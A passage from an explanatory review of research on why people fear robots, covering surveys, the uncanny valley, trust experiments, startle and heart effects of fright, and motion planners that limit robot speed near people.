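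- It might malfunction and hurt someone. One man had seen a video of a humanoid thrashing about after a fall.
- Its purpose was unclear. One woman found both robots' movements hard to predict, but was more uneasy about the humanoid because she couldn't tell what it was for.
- It was unfamiliar. A woman in her fifties wrote that humanoids "do not feel familiar yet".
- It would be frightening to meet in the dark, as a woman in her twenties wrote.

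The first two reasons concern what the robot might do more than how it looks. People have seen small delivery robots do one simple job, but a machine with arms and legs could do many things, some of them harmful. This same range of abilities led one man to consider instead whether the humanoid could help him if he were in danger.

Darkness made both robots more welcome. People chose the delivery robot over no robot 68% of the time at night and 51% by day, and the humanoid 37% of the time at night and 19% by day. Some wrote that a robot on a dark street gave them something to rely on, or that its light made the street feel safer.

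The survey can't show that a human shape caused the worry, because the robots also differed in size and job. Respondents had read that the delivery robot was small and carried parcels and food, while the humanoid patrolled for security and helped pedestrians. A patrolling robot may reassure people, but it may also suggest that the street needs a patrol. The pictures were still, so no robot walked up behind anyone, and respondents could choose the safer-looking street without being afraid of the other.

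The simulated answers are even weaker evidence. In Gemma's answers, the share choosing the humanoid over no robot rose from 8% by day to 65% at night, far more than among people. Both models also chose the delivery robot less often when simulating older people, but the human respondents were all in their twenties, thirties or fifties, so this can't be checked against answers from real people over 60.

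### The uncanny valley

One man in the survey wrote that if there had to be a robot, he wanted one that was machine-like and didn't resemble a human. A well-known explanation for such reactions is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human and they suddenly find it eerie. On a graph of liking against human likeness, this drop forms a valley, and liking recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a healthy person. Mori thought that movement made the valley deeper.

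Testing properly for an uncanny valley takes many robots, from plainly mechanical to almost human. The Seoul survey had only two. Its result could reflect a valley, a steady dislike of human likeness, or a dislike of large robots. But if the humanoid in the pictures was still obviously a machine, Mori's curve would predict that people would like it more than a box on wheels.

The uncanny valley hypothesis remains disputed. Some studies have found a dip near the human end of the scale, while others have found no dip or only part of the pattern. Much of this evidence comes from people rating pictures and videos. Human likeness is also hard to measure on a single scale, because a robot can have realistic skin but a stiff neck. A rival explanation is that such mismatches unsettle people, however human the robot looks overall.

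Finding something eerie is also different from being afraid of it. In an earlier analysis of the NAO encounter, Baddoura, Venture and a colleague found that students felt moderate to high familiarity and some strangeness, but few were very frightened.

### The robot in the Nanjing hospital

The lifelike robot in the Nanjing hospital had a woman's face, long dark hair and a white medical uniform. A visitor complained on 25 November that it looked frightening, and the hospital removed it the next day. In *“把人吓飞”的仿真机器人进医院，合适吗*, a commentary in China Youth Daily, Xi Congcong (2026) attributes the fright partly to the uncanny valley, while acknowledging that researchers dispute the idea. The details he gives suggest at least three possible causes.

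One possible cause of the fear is the robot's appearance. If the uncanny valley was responsible, people must have noticed that the robot looked almost but not quite human. They may instead have briefly mistaken it for a real person who was behaving strangely, in which case it frightened them because it looked convincingly human.

The robot's posture may have mattered as much. Its head hung down in the photograph that spread online, but commenters on the post said it raised its head when working normally. A person standing motionless with their head down and hair hanging would probably alarm people too. If posture was the main problem, a less alarming standby position might have solved it.

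The robot also stood directly opposite an escalator. A member of staff told Upstream News that people coming up might suddenly see "a person" there and get a fright. That would be a startle, which a less lifelike robot might also cause in the same spot. Xi adds that people in a hospital are already tense, which is plausible but untested.

The hospital removed the robot, so nobody found out whether raising its head or moving it away from the escalator would have been enough. Unlike the Seoul survey, this case involved a live encounter, but the evidence for it is a complaint and an online post. Many of the people who then called the robot frightening may have seen only the photograph, and there is no count of visitors who walked past it without minding.

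### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

A robot's gestures and gaze also affect how human it seems, and researchers can change these without changing its body. In July 2026, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues reported a live experiment with Pepper in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Pepper is the wheeled humanoid that Akalin and colleagues used for their quiz.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men talked with the robot Pepper while a hidden person controlled it from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" with half of the men, but stayed motionless with the rest while using the same script. The men chatted with it, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved well in the first two rounds, but in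 the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and argued illogically.

Topoglu and colleagues used a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain, tested saliva for the hormone oxytocin, and asked the men how much they trusted the robot. They also counted how often the men took its advice. The men trusted the robot less and took its advice less often when it made errors. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in brain areas that people use to think about other minds. Oxytocin, better known for its role in bonding, also rose, and men with higher levels trusted the robot less. The researchers interpret this as vigilance towards a partner who breaks social rules.

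Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot, while Drexel University reports a sharp fall for both robots. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, by four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled those errors. The safest reading is that people lost trust in both robots, but that brain activity, oxytocin and trust were more closely linked when the robot was expressive.

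In the main procedure, the errors always came last in a session of about two and a half hours, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the change. Additional analyses, including one with the order varied, gave only weak support for the main pattern. The brain measurements don't show fear either. The team measured trust rather than fear, and a man can stop trusting a robot's advice on desert islands without feeling threatened by it. All 50 participants were men, as were the 19 in Hiroi and Ito's experiment, so neither study shows how women would react.

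## Who is most affected, and does the fear wear off?

The volunteers in robot experiments are mostly young and healthy, and sometimes all men, so their reactions may be a poor guide to those of the woman in Macau, who was in her seventies. People certainly differ in how strongly they react, as Liu and colleagues' sensitivity factors suggest, but predicting who will be sensitive is much harder.

### Experience with robots

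The evidence conflicts on whether people who know robots fear them less. Takayama and Pantofaru found in 2009 that people with experience of robots stayed closer to them. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (2022), Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived safety between 14 experienced and 34 inexperienced people. Their participants sat at a table fitting small parts into boxes while a lightweight robot arm moved cubes in front of them. The arm slowed as people got closer and could always stop before they ran into it.

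The researchers think the arm was so small and slow that beginners soon felt as safe as everyone else. That may be right, but with groups of 34 and 14, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, and could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

Experience is also hard to separate from attitude, because people who like robots are more likely to seek them out. But general attitudes only weakly predicted reactions in Molan and colleagues' live test. Mumm and Mutlu's gaze experiment suggests that people's opinion of the robot in front of them may matter more.

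### Older people

Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, tested people closer in age to the woman in Macau. A wheeled humanoid guided 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a 10-metre path in a hospital. Each person walked with it in four ways, in random order: beside it without touching, holding its wrist, linking arms, and resting a forearm on its arm.

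After each walk, participants rated how afraid, nervous and hostile they felt. These negative moods averaged between 1.01 and 1.06 in all four conditions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Positive mood averaged between 4.08 and 4.26. Even when they walked without contact, participants rated their feeling of safety at 4.83 out of 5 and their tension at 1.08.

The walks did not improve their opinion of robots. These are their average scores on the NARS attitude scale, where higher means more negative:

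| Attitude towards | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with robots | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Robots' influence on society | 2.77 | 3.06 |
| Emotions in interaction with robots | 2.71 | 2.84 |

None of these changes was significant. Heart rate barely changed. Among the 14 people with usable recordings, it averaged 78.3 beats per minute beforehand and 79.0 with the robot. Skin conductance peaks were somewhat larger when people linked arms with the robot or rested a forearm on it than when they didn't touch it. The robot's warm surface may have contributed.

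These participants showed almost no fear, but they were an unusually safe group to test. They were fit, had no cognitive impairment, and came from mailing lists of people interested in research. The robot announced when it was about to set off or stop, and never exceeded 0.5 metres per second. An experimenter steered it from about 2 metres behind. Participants gave their mood ratings aloud to an interviewer, so some may have given more positive ratings to be polite. The study can't show how a frail person, who might fall if startled, would react to a robot they hadn't agreed to meet.

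Leven and colleagues also compared their participants with a younger group from another study, probably students, whose average age was 24.7. The older people had less negative attitudes, with an average score of 2.54 against 3.53 for the younger group. The team suggests this is because younger people see more videos of robots out of control. But 21 of the 24 older people were women, and the two groups met different robots in different studies, so age may not be the reason.

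### Gender, culture and anxiety

The best evidence on gender is still Leichtmann and Nitsch's 2020 meta-analysis, which found small or inconsistent effects on the distance people keep from robots. Distance is only a rough sign of fear, though, so men and women could differ in how frightened they feel.

The effect of culture is harder to assess because studies in countries such as Germany, Kazakhstan, Sweden and Canada have used different robots, tasks and questionnaires. A fair comparison would need the same encounter in several countries.

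Anxiety disorders could strongly affect how someone reacts to a robot. An exaggerated startle response is a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder, so someone with the disorder might react more strongly to a sudden movement. Someone with social anxiety might find a robot easier to deal with than a stranger. Experiments on healthy volunteers can't test either possibility.

Shyness in children is a related trait but not a disorder. *Do Shy Preschoolers Interact Differently When Learning Language With a Social Robot?* reports that shy children showed fewer positive reactions to a robot than other children. This isn't good evidence of fear, because shy children also hold back with unfamiliar people.

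### Flinching without other signs of fear

Some researchers have assumed that people with disabilities are more sensitive to a robot's sudden movements and noises. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, Drolshagen, Pfingsthorn and colleagues (2021) traced one such claim to the researchers who made it, and they confirmed that it rested on personal estimates. Drolshagen's team then ran its own study with ten participants in a German sheltered workshop, a non-profit workplace for people with disabilities. The participants were aged 21 to 60 and had a range of mental, physical and visual disabilities.

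A collaborative arm handed each person small wooden sticks to check for size. It moved at about 0.26 metres per second and stopped at five distances, from 10 to 50 centimetres beyond the front edge of the person's desk. The arm came far closer than the 2 metres that Arai and colleagues recommended in 2010, but it also moved slower than their speed limit.

Five of the ten people flinched as the arm moved to the 10-centimetre position, and three flinched as it moved to 20 centimetres. Two flinched both times, so six flinched at least once. Yet the team concluded that the robot caused no fear or discomfort at any time.

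People flinched only while the researcher was repositioning the arm, not while the robot was handing over sticks. During the handovers, nobody turned away or seemed distracted by the arm, and five people smiled at it. After the arm had been repositioned, everyone went back to it except one person in a wheelchair, who may have found moving inconvenient. Supervisors later asked a few participants what they thought. Their answers ranged from enthusiasm to boredom because the arm was so slow, and none of them mentioned fear.

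Drolshagen and colleagues suggest that the flinches showed distrust of the researcher, not the robot. A simpler explanation is that people startle when a large object comes towards them, whether or not they distrust anyone. One person who flinched also smiled at the robot, so a flinch doesn't always mean that someone is afraid of working with it.

The study is weaker evidence that nobody was afraid. The team used no fear questionnaire, because most participants had some mental impairment, and they counted the flinches as changes in posture instead of negative reactions. Someone could have been frightened for a second and recovered before the next handover. The apparent preference for short distances may also have had little to do with feeling safe, since all ten participants had to lean forward to reach the arm at 50 centimetres.

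### Habituation and sensitization

Habituation is the weakening of a response with repeated exposure to its cause. A worker might jump the first time a robot arm starts up and hardly notice it by the twentieth. The response can return after a break or a change, so the worker might jump again if the arm started moving differently.

In sensitization, by contrast, the response grows with repetition. This is more likely when the event is intense or unpleasant, or when the person is already on edge. If the arm had nearly hit the worker, they might become more tense each time it started up.

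In studies with slow arms and willing participants, people mostly seem to get used to the robot, and this can begin quickly. Tusseyeva and colleagues had each person work beside their robot arm in four blocks of four minutes, with a different motion program in each. They used every possible order of programs equally often, so they could separate the effects of time and program. Average perceived safety rose from 3.91 out of 5 in the first block to 4.27 in the second, a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations, but hardly improved after that (it was 4.30 in the third). People were also less nervous in the fourth block than in the first, although that difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

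Behaviour can change within a session too. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), beginners sharing a workspace with a robot arm paused less after about 30 minutes and spent more time moving while the arm was moving. Their comfort was higher and steadier when the arm needed less of the space they were using. But the arm never failed or suddenly changed how it moved, so the experiment can't show whether their new ease would have lasted after a surprise.

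Some of the calming in such experiments may have nothing to do with the robot. In the sheltered workshop, five people were restless or worked unusually fast for about 20 minutes on the first day, when there was no robot in the room. They were getting used to the cameras and to being in a study. Without that session, the researchers might have thought the change came from people getting used to the robot.

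### Over days and weeks

Longer studies have mostly looked at social robots, which talk with people. In *I Can See It in Your Eyes*, 52 students at Uppsala University chatted and played a geography game with a robot head in three sessions about a week apart. *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025) followed people over four sessions with a robot called EMAH and asked how creepy or uncanny it seemed. The average scores were:

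| Study and measure | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I Can See It in Your Eyes*: threat (1 to 5) | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.67 | – |
| *I Can See It in Your Eyes*: discomfort (1 to 7) | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.64 | – |
| *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*: disturbance | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.62 |

Both declines in Uppsala were significant, while the decline with EMAH was not (p = 0.736). The results conflict less than this suggests, because threat fell by about 0.33 standard deviations in Uppsala and disturbance fell by a similar amount, about 0.30, with EMAH. The reported statistics imply that the EMAH analysis included only 13 people, too few to detect a change of that size. The Uppsala students also found the robot barely threatening to begin with, so their fear could not fall much.

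Robots that seem eerie at first may have more eeriness to lose before people are comfortable with them. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (2015), people found two robots less eerie after repeated interactions. Geminoid HI-2 had seemed extremely eerie at first. Robovie R2, which looks more neutral, became less eerie however it behaved towards people. Habituation could explain this, but people may also have learned that the robots were harmless.

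The closest thing to sensitization comes from *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, a study in Winnipeg in 2021. Fourteen people aged 66 to 88, all living alone, kept a conversational robot at home for 48 hours. Their anxiety towards robots fell by 0.55 points on a six-point scale, but their discomfort rose by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale. Both changes were large relative to how much they varied between people (d = 1.04 and 1.09). Their attitudes towards robots also became more negative.

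The anxiety went down, so this isn't a clear case of sensitization. The robot was designed to hold a conversation without processing what people said, and it may have become annoying or awkward as the novelty wore off. Pleasant reactions can fade as well. The preschoolers showed more positive reactions to their robot in the first two learning sessions than in later ones.

### Does the body calm down as fast?

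Skin conductance responses weaken with repetition, but it is unclear whether these and other bodily responses fade as quickly as reported fear.

Tusseyeva and colleagues measured both heart rate and perceived safety. They report that people felt safer after the first block but found no matching fall in heart rate. The work itself could have kept people's heart rates up, or they may have been too relaxed at the start for their heart rates to fall much, so the result doesn't show that their bodies were still stressed.

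The Uppsala, Winnipeg and EMAH scores all come from questionnaires, so they can't settle this either. A better test would record workers' skin conductance and reported fear beside the same robot arm on their first day, after a few weeks and after a year. If workers stopped reporting fear long before their skin responses faded, a questionnaire would miss some of the remaining strain.

### Months of exposure and unwilling bystanders

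The studies that Rubagotti and colleagues surveyed include no such year-long test. Most lasted minutes or hours and took place in laboratories. The longer ones they describe ran for up to two months, while a factory worker could spend years beside the same robot arm.

A few studies of older people are longer or involve repeated sessions. In one by Wu and colleagues, described by Leven and colleagues, 11 people used a robot for an hour a week over four weeks. The participants found it easy to use and not threatening, but their negative attitudes didn't change. In a ten-week case study in a care home by Carros and colleagues, most residents enjoyed exercising and playing games with Pepper, though some were sceptical or fearful at first. Neither situation is much like daily work beside a fast industrial arm.

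Even less is known about bystanders. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) compares bystanders with casualties waiting for a robot to transport them, but the people in both roles were study participants. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues analysed recordings of pedestrians who hadn't volunteered, but the encounters were brief, so the recordings can't show how one person's fear changes over months.

Habituation may also work differently for bystanders. Someone who lives on a delivery robot's route could meet it every day, but someone who meets one twice a year might never get used to it. People who are badly frightened the first time may avoid the robot afterwards, and so have little chance to learn that it is harmless. They are also unlikely to volunteer for an experiment, so studies of volunteers probably underestimate how strong the public's fear is and how long it lasts.

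## Can a fright without contact lead to injury or illness?

A fright from a robot may injure a bystander as well as make them avoid the robot afterwards. They might jerk a hand into a moving tool, lose their balance, or have a heart condition that makes any sudden shock dangerous. A worker who is tense beside a robot arm every day might eventually fall ill. The evidence for these outcomes is very uneven, and much of it comes from outside robotics.

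### The startle reflex

The first movement in a fright is often a reflex. It starts in the lower brainstem and passes through only a few nerve connections before it reaches the muscles, according to *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders*. The eyes close, the face grimaces, the neck and trunk bend forward, and the elbows bend. This can be seen as a defensive stance that keeps the body as stable as possible, so it may help someone stay upright. But it also shuts their eyes and tips their head forward, possibly towards a robot arm in front of them.

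Holliger, Zipser‐Mohammadzada and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence*, timed the startle reflex in ten healthy young adults. A loudspeaker 0.3 metres behind the seated volunteers' heads played a very loud tone (120 decibels) at unpredictable intervals. Their neck muscles became active after about 59 milliseconds, their shoulder muscles after 71 and their upper arms after 76. A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels less than 4 centimetres in 71 milliseconds. A worker can therefore start to flinch before the arm has moved far, and well before deciding to do anything.

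The reflex fades quickly with repetition. Neck muscles reacted to 56% of the tones in the first block of ten, but only 13% in the fourth. If the reflex fades in the same way with robots, the risk is greatest when someone first encounters one.

It also depends heavily on how strong the stimulus is. *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles* tested sounds of two intensities on 15 people. *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles* reports how often each muscle became active:

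| Muscle | At 116 decibels | At 80 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower back | 70% | 9% |
| Neck | 47% | 3% |
| Front of the shoulder | 19% | 0% |

The main feature of a startling stimulus is its sudden onset, and even a 60-decibel sound can startle someone if it reaches full volume almost instantly, according to *In the Blink of an Eye*. Touches and sights can also trigger the startle reflex. A quiet robot arm that speeds up smoothly may therefore startle people less than one whose brake releases with a bang.

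People also seem to startle less when they are busy. In *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing*, Koppold (2026) had 235 people do a task both under threat and in safety. Their startle responses were generally weaker during the task than between trials. In *Involvement of the reticulospinal system in the control of locomotion*, loud sounds made the neck muscles react only 9.1% of the time while people walked or moved their ankles. A worker absorbed in a job might therefore flinch less than someone sitting and waiting for a noise, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

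A startle can affect what people do after the flinch is over. Thackray and Touchstone found in 1970 that people were worse at a tracking task for a few seconds after a startling noise. A similar lapse could matter to someone driving a forklift past a robot.

### Flinching into a hazard

Limiting a robot arm's speed can make a collision less dangerous, but it doesn't limit how fast a person moves. Suppose an arm approaches a worker's hand at 0.25 metres per second and the worker jerks the hand towards it at 1 metre per second. They meet at 1.25 metres per second, five times the arm's speed. The worker could also pull away from the arm and hit a sharp edge or a hot surface.

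Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2022), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, designed a controller to keep the share of people who move involuntarily, from startle or surprise, below a chosen limit. They ran an experiment with 29 participants to find out how often people react. According to *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), they studied how the robot's speed and its distance from the person affected the relative frequency of involuntary movements, which they took as a sign that a situation might be psychologically unsafe.

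The controller then works in four steps:

1. A designer chooses what share of involuntary reactions is acceptable.
2. The controller takes the current distance between the robot and the person.
3. It looks up the highest speed at which the expected share of reactions stays within the limit.
4. If the robot's planned movement is faster than that, the controller slows it down.

For example, suppose that 3 out of 29 people react at a particular speed and distance. That is about 10%, so a designer who accepts only 5% would have to make the robot slower or keep it further away. (These are invented numbers to show how the rule works.)

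The speed limits in the preprint, *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), closely follow a straight line:

v = 0.03 + 1.5 · d

Here v is the maximum speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. At 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's task calls for 0.8 metres per second at that distance, the controller has to cut its speed by about a fifth. The line also gives these limits:

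| Distance | Speed limit | Time to contact at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.56 s |
| 0.2 m | 0.33 m/s | 0.61 s |
| 0.3 m | 0.48 m/s | 0.63 s |
| 0.4 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.63 s |

The time to contact hardly changes, although the speed limit more than triples. We would expect this if people flinch when an arm is about 0.6 seconds from reaching them, whatever its speed. The result fits the time-to-contact explanation better than the earlier skin conductance experiments do, but doesn't prove it, because the pattern could also come from the kind of equation the team fitted to its data.

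The limits are much less strict than the 2010 recommendation by Arai and colleagues to keep an arm 2 metres away and below 0.5 metres per second. That recommendation was meant to avoid mental strain, while this controller is only meant to prevent sudden movements by the worker. A worker could sit still beside an arm that stays within these limits but intensely dislike being there.

Kirschner and colleagues validated the controller with 11 people, and it prevented involuntary movements in five out of six cases. This result is encouraging but imprecise. If the six cases were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%. The original sample was also small, so even if none of its 29 people reacted to a particular approach, up to about 10% of similar people might.

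In the sheltered workshop study by Drolshagen and colleagues, a robot arm moved at about 0.26 metres per second, and three out of ten people flinched when it moved to 20 centimetres beyond the edge of their desk. The line above would allow a faster speed, 0.33 metres per second, at 20 centimetres. The comparison is rough because Drolshagen's team measured from the desk and not from the person's body, but it suggests that limits based on one group may not protect another.

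None of this measures injuries. Most flinches are harmless, and an injury requires several things to go wrong. If a worker flinched at one approach in 1,000, one flinch in 50 brought a hand into contact with something dangerous, and one such contact in ten caused an injury, there would be one injury per 500,000 approaches. At 1,000 approaches per shift, that would be one injury every 500 shifts, or about two years of work. These rates are invented, and habituation would probably make flinches less frequent. But with rates like these, even rare flinches could matter in a factory, and an injury would almost never occur in an experiment with a few dozen people.

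There is therefore good evidence that a robot's movement can make people flinch, and it's clear how a flinch could injure someone. How often flinches cause injuries is unknown.

### Losing one's balance

An older pedestrian frightened by a robot may be in more danger from falling than from the robot itself. Falls are the leading cause of accidental injury in older adults and contribute to more than 600,000 deaths worldwide each year (Wagner, Chaudhari and Merfeld, 2021, *Might Vestibular “Noise” Cause Subclinical Balance Impairment and Falls?*). The harm would be serious even if only a tiny proportion of falls involved a frightening robot, but nobody can estimate that proportion from existing experiments.

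Balance experiments make it plausible that a fright without contact could lead to injury. In the pilot study *Assessment of Startle Response and Its Prepulse Inhibition Using Posturography*, an unexpected sound changed people's posture enough for a platform under their feet to detect it, but a detectable sway is far less severe than a fall. *Evidence for Startle Effects due to Externally Induced Lower Limb Movements* discusses a closer case, in which an unexpected jolt to the body, such as a slip, sets off an unwanted movement that may contribute to a fall if the person doesn't counteract it. Unlike a robot appearing behind someone, though, the jolt itself disturbs the person's balance.

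Fear also affects balance more slowly. *New Insights on Emotional Contributions to Human Postural Control* describes an experiment by Brown and Frank in which healthy young adults stood on a platform 0.8 metres high and received an unpredictable push forwards. They leaned away from the edge and stiffened. Fear of falling also predicts later falls in older people, but partly because people with poor balance have good reason to be afraid. We can't tell from either finding whether fear of a robot would have the same effect.

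A frightened person might also fail to move out of the way. Koppold's participants partly froze under threat, swaying less, and responded faster but less accurately. They froze about as much when they could predict when the threat would come as when they couldn't, so a person could see a robot coming and still react badly.

Care homes are an obvious place to worry about a fright causing injury or illness. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 people about a proposed robot that would find nursing-home residents and guide them to therapy. They spoke to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Some also took part in focus groups, including one where residents saw a real robot demonstrate possible interactions.

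All the groups worried that residents might fall on the way to therapy. They mentioned a sudden change in fitness, tripping and bumping into things as causes. One therapist wanted residents to be able to lean on the robot, because people often stop on the way and say they feel dizzy.

Fright came up in connection with the robot's approach. Residents wanted it to overtake on their left, adjust its speed and signal as it passed. It should also approach calmly once it had found the person it was looking for. Zhong and Schmiedel write that an unexpected fright could endanger residents because they are so vulnerable. They are summarizing the concern, not quoting a caregiver or reporting an accident.

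The interviews are useful because caregivers see residents stumble and know who is unsteady. But the caregivers were discussing a planned service, so they couldn't report how often the robot had frightened anyone or whether anyone had fallen as a result. A care home could collect that information fairly easily by recording whether a robot was nearby at each fall or near-fall, and how often residents met the robot without trouble.

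### Sudden fright and the heart

A severe fright can also make someone ill without any fall or collision. The medical evidence for this comes from disasters, bad news and other shocks, not from encounters with robots.

A fright releases adrenaline and related hormones, which raise blood pressure and make the heart work harder. Most people recover within minutes. In takotsubo syndrome, however, part of the heart muscle suddenly weakens after severe stress, and the symptoms can resemble those of a heart attack. *Neurohumoral Features of Myocardial Stunning Due to Sudden Emotional Stress* (Wittstein, Thiemann and colleagues, 2005) describes 19 patients whose hearts weakened in this way. Most had received tragic news, but one had been shocked by a surprise party. Their stress hormone levels were several times higher than those of patients with severe heart attacks, and their hearts later recovered.

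Older women are most at risk. In *Clinical Features and Outcomes of Takotsubo (Stress) Cardiomyopathy*, Templin, Ghadri and colleagues (2015) studied 1,750 patients with an average age of 67, about 90% of whom were women. Emotional shocks triggered about 28% of cases, while physical causes such as illness or surgery triggered 36%.

The woman in Macau was in the age group most at risk of the syndrome, but a racing heart and feeling ill don't show that she had it, because both are also common in an ordinary fright.

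Studies of patients can't show how likely a fright is to cause illness, because they leave out everyone who was frightened and stayed well. Earthquakes provide better evidence, since they frighten a whole population at once. *Sudden Cardiac Death Triggered by an Earthquake* (Leor, Poole and Kloner, 1996) studied the earthquake that struck Los Angeles County early one morning in January 1994. Sudden deaths from heart disease rose from an average of 4.6 per day in the week before to 24 on the day of the earthquake. Only three of those 24 deaths happened during unusual physical exertion, so exertion can't explain most of the increase.

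The county had about nine million residents, so there were roughly two extra deaths per million people. Deaths then fell below normal for several days, which suggests that the earthquake killed some people who would have died soon anyway. A robot on a pavement is far less frightening than an earthquake, so the risk to an average passerby must be much lower.

A few people are vulnerable to much milder events. In some forms of long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical system, an alarm clock or a ringing telephone can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. For someone with this disorder, a robot's sudden alarm could matter more than the robot's size or appearance. Designers can avoid sounds that start abruptly, even though they can't tell who in a crowd has the disorder.

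There is strong evidence that an extreme fright can occasionally trigger serious heart problems. It is reasonable to infer that a fright from a robot could trigger them in an especially vulnerable person, but the risk from any one encounter is probably very small.

### Months of work beside a robot

Repeated stress could affect far more people than a sudden heart problem, because a factory worker may spend thousands of hours beside the same robot arm. The best evidence that stressful work damages the heart concerns work in general rather than work with robots. *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) combined data on nearly 200,000 workers in Europe. Workers with job strain, meaning high demands and little control over their work, had about 23% more heart attacks and deaths from heart disease than other workers.

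About 12 in every 1,000 participants had such an event over an average of 7.5 years. If that were the rate without job strain, a 23% increase would mean about three more people in every 1,000. The data were observational, so some of the difference may come from poverty or other disadvantages that often go with stressful jobs.

A robot arm could add to job strain by setting the pace or leaving workers with less control, but this strain is different from fear that the arm will hit them. A worker who is never afraid of being hit can still be exhausted by keeping up with the robot, or lose sleep worrying that it will replace them.

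Argote, Goodman and Schkade (1983), in *The Human Side of Robotics*, interviewed workers before and after their factory installed its first robot. Those who operated it reported more stress afterwards, but their duties had also changed, as they handled materials less and monitored the machine more. The increase therefore can't be attributed to the robot's movements.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American regions with different numbers of industrial robots. Regions with more robots had fewer workplace injuries but more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. These figures include people who had lost their jobs or had never been near a robot, so fear of robot motion probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In German data that followed individual workers over time, the team found less physically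 demanding work and less disability, but no significant effect on mental health.

Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner (2024) found in *Are They Coming for Us?* that the mental health of workers in Germany got worse as their industries installed more robots, and pointed to worries about job security as one reason. This conflicts with the other German result, but neither study measured how fast the robots moved or how close they came to anyone.

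Short experiments can measure well-being and anxiety, but not illness. Bortot and colleagues found lower well-being beside an arm that moved unpredictably, and other experiments found more anxiety when an arm moved faster. If such effects lasted for years, they could plausibly damage someone's health, but they could also disappear within weeks as the worker got used to the arm. The experiments described so far were all too short to settle this.

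There is fairly strong evidence that stressful work can cause chronic illness, but only weak evidence that fear of a robot's motion does. A good test would change the motion without changing the pace of work. Half the workers could have an arm that moves fast and then waits, and the other half one that moves slowly and waits less, so that both groups finish the same number of parts per hour. Everyone would need the same job security and the same control over when the arm starts. If the workers with the faster arm had higher blood pressure, slept worse or took more sick leave after a year, the motion itself would be the likely cause.

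## Can a robot plan its motion to cause less fear, and what does that cost?

The simplest way to make a robot less frightening is to slow it down and keep it away from people, but a robot that always does this gets little work done. So engineers have tried fixed limits that apply only near people, planners that weigh discomfort against travel time, and controllers that respond to signs of stress.

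### Fixed limits on speed and distance

With fixed limits, the designer chooses the robot's maximum speed at each distance from a person. The Expectable Motion Unit also caps speed by distance, but it bases the caps on how often people flinch. Fixed limits need no model of what people feel, and an inspector can easily check them.

*Mapping Safe Zones for Co-located Human-UAV Interaction* (2024) proposes such limits for drones. In preliminary experiments, people felt discomfort when a single drone was closer than 2 metres. The researchers called 2 to 3 metres a moderate zone and anything beyond 3 metres safe, and moved these boundaries out by a metre when there were several drones. They left approach speed, direction and noise for later work, so a drone could keep to these distances and still rush towards someone.

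Fixed limits can also waste a lot of time. A robot arm moving 2 metres at 1 metre per second takes 2 seconds. If a worker stands near the second half of the path and the limit there is 0.25 metres per second, the movement takes 1 + 4 = 5 seconds. *PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024), a study of adaptive robot arms, reports that rules tying speed to distance often cause delays and unnecessary idle time. The Expectable Motion Unit reduces this problem by raising the speed limit gradually with distance.

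### Adding discomfort to the cost of a path

A planner can instead treat discomfort as a cost. It generates several possible paths, predicts the travel time and the person's total discomfort for each, and chooses the path with the lowest value of:

J = T + w · D

J is the cost, T is the travel time in seconds, D is the predicted discomfort, and w is a weight the designer chooses.

In this invented example, a robot has to get past someone standing in a hall, and there are three ways to do it:

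| Path | Time | Discomfort | Cost if w = 0.5 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the person | 8 s | 5 | 10.5 | 13 | 23 |
| Small detour | 10 s | 2 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Wide detour | 14 s | 0.5 | 14.25 | 14.5 | 15.5 |

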